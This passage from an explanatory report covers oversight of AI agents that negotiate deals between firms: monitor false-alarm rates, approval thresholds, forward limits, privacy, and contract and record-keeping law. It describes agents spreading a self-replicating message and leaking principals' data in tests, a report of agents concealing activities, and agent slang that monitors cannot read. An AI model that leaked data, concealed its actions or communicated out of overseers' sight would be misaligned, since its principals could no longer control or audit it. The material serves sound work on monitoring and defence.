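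A model can interpret that sentence, but it is slower and more expensive than a rule and may classify the same message differently on another day. It also needs access to the agent's earlier actions. As Luo and Leon-Garcia point out, reading a database can be harmless on its own but may be a leak if the agent then emails an outsider. Other agents sometimes raise the alarm, as a few did in the Google DeepMind mathematics swarm that Clark describes, but a firm can't count on that.

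### A thousand false alarms

Suppose a model checks all 100,000 messages, catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 9 or 10 of the 10 harmful messages, but it also flags about 1,000 harmless ones. If *p* is the share of messages that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

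*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.009999) ≈ 0.9%.

Checking one day's alarms at five minutes each would take 84 hours, or a day's work for about 11 people. They would find one real problem in every 106 alarms.

Even if the model caught all ten harmful messages, 99% of the alarms would still be false. For half the alarms to be real, it would have to flag only about one in 10,500 harmless messages.

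A second check helps more. If a slower model reread the flagged messages, kept 90% of the harmful ones and dismissed 95% of the others, people would get about 50 false alarms a day and 8 or 9 real ones. This assumes the two models make mistakes independently, which is optimistic, since a message that misleads one may well mislead the other.

The 95% and 1% figures are invented. The table applies some measured rates from Aegis and Dai and colleagues' log-reading tests to the same 100,000 messages.

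| Monitor | What the test measured | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, which applies an operator's rules | Blocking harmful actions | 100% | 1.2% | 10 | 1,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Recognising altered logs | 49% | 5% | 5 | 5,000 |
| Three people, by majority | Recognising altered logs | 37% | 10% | 4 | 10,000 |

These figures are only a rough guide, because neither test used messages between agents at different firms. Aegis's perfect score comes from 48 attacks that its own developers picked. In the other test, altered logs were as common as genuine ones, so readers had good reason to stay alert. Someone who expects one harmful message in 10,000 would probably do worse.

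### Checking only commitments

The company could instead check only commitments. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 messages are commitments, and 6 of the 10 harmful messages are among them. The monitor that catches 95% and wrongly flags 1% would then perform like this:

| | All messages | Commitments only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages checked | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful messages among them | 10 | 6 |
| Real alarms | 9 or 10 | 5 or 6 |
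| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 36% |

One person could check these roughly 16 alarms in under an hour and a half. The monitor is only as accurate as before, but harmful messages are 60 times as common among the messages it checks. If only two of the ten harmful messages were commitments, the share of real alarms would fall to 16%, which would still be manageable.

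The drawback is that four harmful messages go unchecked. One of them might be an email in which an agent reveals its price limit, because such an email doesn't commit the firm to anything. A fixed rule could catch some of these emails by holding any outgoing message that contains the exact figure. If the limit were $100, the rule would catch "we can go to $100" but not "we can go a little over ninety-nine".

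### Loops, long chains and unusual contacts

Some attacks consist of messages that each look harmless, so a monitor has to look at the pattern of contacts. The internal platform that Microsoft Research attacked already had some limits on agents' activity. Agents had to wait 30 minutes between posts, could use their tools only so often, and lost access to some tools if other agents voted them down. A cap on actions finally stopped the self-spreading message without anyone interpreting the text.

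After the tests, Microsoft Research recommended limiting how many times agents can pass a message on, quarantining suspected outbreaks and adding friction to slow a message's spread. It gave no detection rates for these measures. A limit of three forwards would have ended the loop in its test, but four of the six agents would still have received the message, and each would probably have disclosed its principal's data.

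Counting how many times a message has been forwarded is harder when agents rewrite it, as one did in another of Microsoft's tests. Software outside the model therefore has to keep the count. Whenever an agent sends a message in response to another, that software would give the new message a count one higher than the earlier message's. When a message goes from firm A to firm B, the count continues only if firm B's software also supports it.

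Firm A can watch for unusual contacts using only its own mail log. It could raise an alarm if its agent writes to 30 new addresses in an hour, or if three strangers write to the agent within a few seconds about the same audit. But the alarm for new addresses would also go off whenever the agent asked 30 new suppliers for a quote. The classifier in Dangol's metadata study did much worse on combinations of agents missing from its training data, so a monitor that has learned firm A's normal traffic might also do worse when the firm changes suppliers.

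The operator of Microsoft's platform could trace a message from one agent to the next. Firm A can follow a message only as far as its first outside contact. A mail provider that serves several firms in a chain could see more, but it has no particular reason to look.

### Approval at the point of commitment

A firm can also require a person's approval before its agent commits to anything large. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose a design for this in procurement. One agent negotiates with suppliers, another analyses the market and a third tracks stock. Every message to a supplier passes through software that checks who will receive it, whether it contains restricted information such as stock levels, and whether it is exploratory or binding. The software can then send the message, block it, edit it or hold it for a person.

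In one example, a supplier offers a multi-year exclusive contract that the agent may not accept on its own. The software holds the deal for the procurement director, who sees the terms, the evidence about the supplier, the market analysis and the rule that triggered the review. The director can approve, reject or change the deal. Routine reorders go through without a review.

The threshold can also change with experience. If, over a quarter, the agent's messages to new suppliers repeatedly come close to revealing confidential information, or the agent accepts unusually thin margins, the system could lower the amount the agent may commit or send every deal with a new supplier to a person. A pattern over three months can justify a stricter limit even when no single message is serious enough to raise an alarm.

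With a $50,000 threshold, firm A's software would hold the email accepting $90 until the manager answered. The threshold should apply to the total committed to firm B over, say, a month, so the agent can't stay under it by splitting the order. Silence from the manager should probably count as refusal. Firm A might lose a good offer that way, but most purchases of parts can wait a few hours.

A lower threshold catches more but takes more of people's time. Suppose 20 of the large company's 1,000 daily commitments exceed $50,000 and 100 exceed $10,000. If each review takes ten minutes, people spend a little over three hours a day on reviews at the higher threshold and nearly 17 at the lower one.

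Approval is less likely to stop bad terms that the manager has already allowed, such as a price of $100. She would be more likely to object if the request also showed the last price paid and any rival offers. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, part of that evidence comes from the firm's own agents, so the director could be shown an invented fact as market analysis. The request should therefore link to the original messages.

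Vendors may also present this differently. Luo and Leon-Garcia know of no widely adopted standard for how software should pause, what it should show the reviewer and how it should record the decision.

### Approving by habit

Luo and Leon-Garcia warn that people review less carefully when approval requests are too frequent or rushed. They cite other work for this and did not test it. In their prototype, a script approved every request, so the runs show that the software can pause and record a decision, but not how a person would decide.

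The supply-chain scenario produced an average of 9.3 requests per run. If a firm made 40 purchases a day this way, its staff would face 372 requests, which would take more than 12 hours at two minutes each. Many managers would probably start clicking "approve" without reading them.

That habit is easy to form because approving everything is nearly always right. If one request in 500 is bad, a manager who approves them all is right 99.8% of the time, and may not hear about the bad ones for months. Careful and careless approvals leave the same entry in her firm's log, so the only possible sign of carelessness there is the time between request and approval.

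People can also misjudge an alert that they read. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff looked into an alert that led to the agents' message board, and advised that the test could continue. Nothing suggests that they did this out of habit.

Firm A could measure the habit by occasionally sending the manager a fake request that she ought to refuse. Suppose she refuses six out of ten. If the monitor sends her 95% of the harmful deals and she refuses those at the same rate, the two together stop about 57% of harmful deals. Firm A would then do better to send her fewer requests than to buy a more sensitive monitor.

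### Can the reader understand the messages?

A monitor can have every message and still not know what the agents mean. In September 2026 Emergence, a New York startup that helps small businesses build AI applications, published a study of eight simulated worlds with ten agents in each. Most of the worlds ran for 16 days. The agents managed resources, built tools, talked and voted on joint decisions.

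La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports that seven worlds each ran on a single model: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max or Mistral Medium 3.5. The eighth ran on a mixture of models. The Grok world died out on the fourth day.

The agents developed their own slang, some of which is easy to follow once explained. According to La Nación, agents in the GPT world used "clean null" 863 times to mean that they had checked for a signal and found none. Other phrases are harder to interpret. A Claude agent wrote, "A paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time." "Cold hands" apparently meant independent reviewers, so the paper had probably improved after three reviews. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) quotes a DeepSeek agent's remark about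 "a valve that can't be ghosted", whose meaning is still unclear.

| World | Messages rated unintelligible, according to The Insider | Highest level, according to La Nación |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 40% | Nearly 55% |
| GPT | 35% | About 50% |
| Claude | 30% | Over 40% |
| DeepSeek | Not given | 20% |
| Qwen and Mistral | Not given | Almost always under 5% |

The two sets of figures are compatible if The Insider's are averages over the whole run. But the outlets disagree about who failed to understand the messages. La Nación reports that it was the researchers. The Insider, which studied Emergence's full report, says that other language models rated the messages and were instructed to judge whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning. The Insider's account is more specific and probably right. If so, the 40% is an automated estimate, and nobody yet knows how many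 of the messages would baffle a person who had followed the conversation from the start. Emergence could find out by asking people to explain a sample of messages and comparing their answers with what the agents did next.

Messages with frequent slang can still be easy to understand. The Mistral agents repeated "ledger remembers who" almost 5,000 times, as a reminder that past actions would count against an agent, yet their messages were among the clearest.

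According to The Insider, Emergence itself notes that agents' shared slang doesn't show an intention to hide anything. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) says the company also reported that agents tried to conceal their activities, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

One innocent explanation for shorthand is that it saves effort. *GlossoGen* (2026) tested this by giving agents generous or tight time budgets for a joint task. Agents with generous budgets stayed closer to English, as measured by how well GPT-2, an early language model trained on English text, could predict their messages. Under the tight budget, the most successful runs produced messages that the researchers think most people would struggle to decode without a lot of time and context. Most runs on that budget failed, so this was not a reliable way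 to succeed.

Saving effort explains "clean null" well, but it doesn't explain the sentence about the paper that ate three cold hands, which has 13 words when "three independent reviews improved the paper" has six. A better explanation may be that groups in regular contact tend to settle on shared expressions. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, notes that nobody told Emergence's agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. He has studied the same process in simple models, groups of people and populations of language models. This process can make monitoring harder even when the agents aren't trying to hide anything, because a newcomer who reads one day's messages has missed the conversation in which a phrase got its meaning.

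Firm A's agent and firm B's agent exchange only six emails, which leaves little time for slang to develop. Agents that remember previous deals and trade every week for a year might develop some. Firm A can reduce the risk by having its software hold any commitment that doesn't state the item, unit, quantity and price in plain terms. The manager would then know what she was approving, even if the agents negotiated in slang.

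### Whose messages the monitor reads

Closer monitoring also means more people's messages get read. Many agents work in an employee's own mailbox, where a model that checks everything would read a note from the employee's doctor. It would also read messages from firm B's staff, who may not know that firm A has a monitor. If firm A buys the monitoring from an outside company, that company may receive their messages too.

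False alarms also take up people's time. In the earlier example, a monitor that checked all 100,000 messages would flag about 1,000 harmless ones each day for a person to review. Checking only commitments would reduce that to about ten, mostly about orders and prices.

Firm A can give its agent a separate mailbox and let the monitor read only that mailbox. The monitor can delete its own copy of each message it clears, while the firm keeps the original in an archive that few people can open. Luo and Leon-Garcia recommend that systems that trace agents' actions support redaction and limits on how long they keep data. These protections can conflict with an auditor's need for the full text, so firm A has to decide in advance who may open the archive and for what reason.

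Network-level monitoring can be intrusive even though it doesn't require the text of the messages. If an employee's AI assistant exchanges ten messages in a week with a recruiter's agent, a manager may infer from the addresses and times alone that the employee is looking for another job.

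## What do contract law, record-keeping rules and AI law require?

In most of the United States, firm A's manager probably could not avoid paying the $90,000 invoice by arguing that nobody at her firm agreed to the deal, even if she first heard of it when the invoice arrived.

### A deal that nobody read

The main US text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a template from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws that nearly every state has adopted. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* has the same wording. An electronic agent is a program that acts or responds without a person's review, which fits firm A's purchasing agent.

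A contract normally requires that both sides intend to make it. The Act's drafters explain in their comments that this intention comes from programming and using the machine. In one of their examples, a company's computer sends a purchase order in response to stock data, and the order counts as the company's own act. The manager also cannot argue that firm B's offer never reached her. Under section 15, firm A receives an email when it enters the mail system firm A uses for such messages, even if no one knows it is there.

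The drafters mostly had in mind programs that follow preset rules, but they thought AI might produce agents that act "autonomously, and not just automatically" while the Act was still in use. They expected courts to interpret the definition to include such agents. A language model therefore shouldn't fall outside the Act just because it writes its own emails.

The Act applies only if both firms have agreed to deal electronically. A court can infer this from their conduct, and six emails about a price would be good evidence. The Act leaves the rest of contract law in place, including the US rule that most sales of goods worth $500 or more need a written record that includes a quantity. In the drafters' example, a court would not enforce two emails that agree on a sale of "widgets" without a number, but it could enforce two that agree on 100 widgets for $1,000. Firm A's "Confirmed" doesn't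 include a quantity, but the webhook does.

Under another rule, a sender that prevents the recipient from saving or printing a message can't enforce it against the recipient. Firm B would take a risk if its agent sent the terms in a disappearing chat message that firm A couldn't copy. The rule is less likely to help firm A if it could have saved the message but didn't.

Other countries can enact the newer Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 5, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Under Article 7, an automated system's action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The guide's factors for identifying that user include who deployed the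 system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the running example, all three point to firm A and not to the company that supplies its model. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it, but it is a good indication of how governments expect such cases to be decided.

### What judges have decided so far

Courts have mostly dealt with chatbots that gave customers wrong information. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian passenger booked flights after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot told him he could claim a reduced fare within 90 days, but the airline didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

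The case is weaker authority for agents' deals than its fame suggests. It came from a small-claims tribunal, and the passenger won because the airline had been careless about its chatbot's statement, not because the chatbot had made a contract. The case is more relevant to careless promises. For example, firm B's agent might promise delivery within a week without checking with anyone. If firm A relied on that promise and lost money, firm B could hardly blame its software.

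The case also shows that missing records can weaken a party's case. The passenger had a screenshot of the chat. The airline relied on contract terms that it didn't produce, so that defence failed. It also produced no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, and the tribunal inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline.

A German court reached a similar result in 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a cosmetic treatment company responsible when its chatbot falsely described two doctors as specialists. The company had argued that the chatbot was a third party. The court allowed an appeal, so the ruling may change. In California, a 2025 law, AB 316, bars businesses from defending a civil claim by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or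 whether the harm was foreseeable.

A Chinese court decided the other way. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a chatbot that gave a user the wrong location for a university campus and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that AI cannot express legal intent, so the promise wasn't an offer from the company behind it. The company had also warned users about errors.

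The outcome of the Hangzhou ruling is easy to accept, since no sensible user would think a software company had authorised its chatbot to make a bet about university campuses. But its reasoning is harder to apply to the running example, because firm B set up its agent to make offers and intended to sell, even though the program chose the words. If courts took the ruling literally, firm B could back out of any sale its agent made, and buyers would have to insist on a person's signature.

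The most prominent US ruling on agents concerns access to websites. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser logged into customers' Amazon accounts and placed orders. A judge issued a temporary order barring the agent from Amazon in March 2026, but the order never took effect, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on 4 August.

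McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, reports that the appeals judges called the agent "a tool, not a person", so the customer, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The court relied partly on Comet's instructions passing through the customer's own device, so the result might differ for an agent that connects directly from its provider's servers.

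This fits the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, whose drafters also call an electronic agent a tool. But the judges limited their ruling to computer-access law and expressly declined to set up a legal regime for agents. They also left Amazon free to restrict agents through its terms of service. So if the terms of firm B's online ordering site banned agents, firm A could breach them by ordering through an agent, even if the order was a valid contract.

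### Over the limit

Suppose firm A's AI agent agrees to pay $105 a unit when its limit is $100. An employee who does this may still bind the firm if the firm led the other side to believe that the employee had permission. Lawyers call this apparent authority, and *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies it to chatbots that make promises to customers. Whether a promise binds the firm then depends on how the firm presented the chatbot, not on its private instructions.

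An AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense, because a legal agent has to be a person. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) describes an alternative in the Restatement, an influential summary of US law, under which a person can be bound by contracts made through an instrument. In the example given, a man lets his dog fetch beer from a shop, which sends him the bill. If the dog later fetches beer without permission, the owner still has to pay, because he has used the dog as an instrument for making contracts.

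Either way, firm A would probably owe the extra $5 a unit, or $5,000 in all, if firm B had no reason to suspect a limit. Firm A can protect itself by telling firm B beforehand that no order above $50,000 is valid without the manager's written approval. This would make it much harder for firm B to claim that it reasonably relied on the agent's "Confirmed", and it wouldn't reveal the price limit.

There is less guidance for cases where the other side has some reason for suspicion. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* argues that asking whether an AI can form a contract is less useful than asking whether the agent stayed within the authority its principal had delegated. To decide whether it did, a court would need the grant of authority, the approval and the instructions in force when the agent acted.

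### When a program makes a mistake

Suppose an agent mistakenly accepts $900 instead of $90. Contract law sometimes releases a party that made a mistake about the terms, but usually only if the other side knew or should have known about the mistake. When programs act for both sides, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts.

The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2*. B2C2's trading program had offered to sell the cryptocurrency ether at about 10 bitcoin per unit, far above the market price. A failure on Quoine's trading platform caused its software to place buy orders for two customers, and the platform matched them with B2C2's offers. Quoine argued that the customers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2's programmer had set out to exploit such errors.

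The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind. They asked whether, when he wrote the program, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They would also have counted anything he learned between writing the program and the trade. They accepted that he had chosen the extreme price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and Quoine's argument failed. They also found that the customers were mistaken about how the platform would work, not about the terms of the trade.

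One judge, Lord Mance, dissented. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, he would have allowed a court to set a contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen an obvious and fundamental error, whenever it occurred.

The court stressed that the programs in this case were deterministic. The majority's test suits such programs, which do exactly what their authors wrote, better than it suits firm B's sales agent. Nobody at firm B decided in advance how the agent would respond to an offer of $900, and it might respond differently tomorrow. The agent's instructions would be the best evidence of intent. If it was instructed to accept at once whenever a buyer seemed to have misplaced a decimal point, firm A would have a strong case. If the instructions didn't mention errors, the majority's test might leave firm A owing $900,000, while Lord Mance's would probably release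 it.

The optional Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law is closer to Lord Mance's view. It would stop firm B from relying on the acceptance if firm A could not reasonably have expected it and firm B knew, or should have known, that firm A didn't expect it. Both conditions are probably met at $900, but probably not at $105 unless firm A's agent had earlier revealed its $100 limit. That leak would help firm A, because an email in firm B's own mailbox would show that $105 was too high. Firm B could reply that only its agent had read the email. The drafters considered a rule on what a party "knows" through its system, but left the matter to judges.

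US law has no equally specific answer. Under section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an individual who makes an error when dealing with another party's electronic agent can cancel the transaction only if they had no chance to correct the error, report it promptly and haven't benefited from the goods. An employee who mistakenly orders 1,000 parts instead of 100 from firm B's agent might qualify. The rule doesn't cover errors by firm A's agent, because it isn't an individual. The drafters leave those errors mainly to the general law of mistake.

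Firms can better protect themselves against errors in orders by agreeing on a check. Suppose firms A and B agree to compare the quantity in each order with the quantity in their emails, and a transmission error changes 1,000 units to 10,000. If firm A does the agreed check but firm B skips one that would have found the error, firm A can avoid the effect of the wrong order.

### Does the legal framework exist?

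US states have had rules on contracts between two programs for about 25 years, and the UN text was more than a year old when Anthropic published its account of Project Deal, the office market where agents traded employees' belongings. Anthropic wrote in that account that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet", which is wrong for the basic question of whether such a deal can bind anyone.

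The legal framework is incomplete. None of the decisions above involved two language models negotiating a contract. Courts have barely considered what a firm knows when only its agent has read a message, or when a model's unpredictable output counts as a mistake. The existing rules determine who is bound but don't require either side to keep evidence of how the agents reached their agreement. While drafting the UN text, UNCITRAL considered a duty to disclose information such as operation logs, but left such duties to other laws.

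Contracts can fill some of these gaps. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft, written for the European Law Institute, of standard terms for two businesses that use automated systems. The institute had not approved the May 2026 draft when it was released. Firm A and firm B can agree on who bears the cost of an agent's error without waiting for the final version.

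### Which messages a firm must keep

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows firms to meet record-keeping duties with electronic records, but it doesn't create those duties. They come from tax law, industry rules and other sources, so firm A's obligations depend on its business. The Act's drafters advise keeping an email's addressing and routing information along with its text, because nobody knows in advance what will matter. Firm A also has a practical reason to keep everything for at least four years, the usual US time limit for suing over a sale of goods.

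Securities firms have much stricter duties. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers and dealers to keep the business-related communications they send and receive, and any approvals of them, for three years. The records must be easy to access for the first two years. The rule lets firms keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or in a system with a time-stamped audit trail from which they can recreate the original after someone changes or deletes it.

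The rule applies regardless of which app carried the message. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million for failing to keep business messages that employees had sent by personal text, WhatsApp and private email. In September 2022, 16 Wall Street firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion in total for similar failures. The SEC didn't need to show that any of the messages concealed fraud.

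These cases involved people, but the rule covers the firm's communications and has no exception for messages that a program wrote. If a broker's agent accepted a price in a spreadsheet comment that the broker didn't archive, the broker would probably be breaking the rule in the same way as one whose trader used WhatsApp. It is less clear whether the agent's reasoning counts as a communication, since the agent doesn't send it to anyone.

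The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, warned in its oversight report for 2026 that AI agents may act without a person's approval, exceed their authority, or take so many steps that the result is hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor agents' access, track their actions and decide when a person must be involved. This was guidance under existing rules and did not create a new duty to log what agents do.

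### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does contain logging duties, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Whoever builds a high-risk system | The system must be able to record events automatically |
| 19 | The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
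| 26 | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses it | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 50 | The provider of any system meant to interact directly with people | Design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious |

High-risk systems include safety components of certain products, as well as systems for listed purposes such as hiring staff, assessing a person's creditworthiness or managing critical infrastructure safely. Buying parts from another company isn't on the list, so Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't apply to a $90,000 order by firm A's agent. A larger order wouldn't change this, because the classification depends on what the system is for. If firm A used the same agent to screen job applicants, the logging duties could apply to that use.

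The logging duties haven't started yet, even for high-risk systems. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Six months is also a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a commercial dispute. Firm B's accountant asked about the approval after six months, which might have been just too late.

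Article 50 applies more widely, because it doesn't depend on whether a system is high-risk. Its duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI has applied since 2 August 2026. If firm A's agent writes to a salesperson at firm B, the salesperson should be able to learn that the writer is a program. But the duty protects people, so it doesn't clearly apply when the only reader is firm B's agent. A notice that an AI wrote an email also wouldn't show who had authorised the email.

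### Limits on keeping and reading messages

Firm A can't solve the problem by keeping every message forever, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a firm to have a legal basis for storing personal data, keep only what it needs for a stated purpose, and delete or anonymise the data when that purpose ends. An order's price and quantity raise few difficulties, but the agent's context can also end up containing sensitive personal data, such as a forwarded thread in which an employee explains a medical absence. Data protection law also overrides the AI Act's six-month minimum where the two conflict.

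Laws on intercepting messages also limit what can be recorded. The EU's ePrivacy Directive generally forbids anyone but the users to record or monitor communications without consent. It makes an exception for legally authorised recording in the course of lawful business that provides evidence of a commercial transaction. That exception fits the agents' six emails well, but it is a poor fit for a monitor that reads everything in an employee's mailbox. US federal law usually allows recording if one party to the conversation consents, but some states, including California, require everyone's consent for confidential conversations. Firm A can keep an email that firm B sent to it. It is less clear whether an outside company can lawfully read the exchange as it happens, and California plaintiffs have sued over chat services that work this way.

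Employees have some right to privacy even on a work account. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer read an engineer's private messages on an account he had opened at its request to answer customers. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy. They hadn't properly checked whether the employer had told him in advance about the monitoring and its extent, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. Firm A should therefore tell its staff before it monitors mailboxes that people and agents share.

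### Standards in progress

Laws rarely specify what a log entry for an agent must contain, but technical standards could supply that detail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity.

Its early output was mostly questions. NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents and published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents, control what they may do and link their actions to a responsible person. The paper proposed a demonstration project and asked how to log agents' actions in a way that outsiders can verify. NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private firms, so firm B would have to follow a future standard only if a regulator adopted it or firm A wrote it into their contract.
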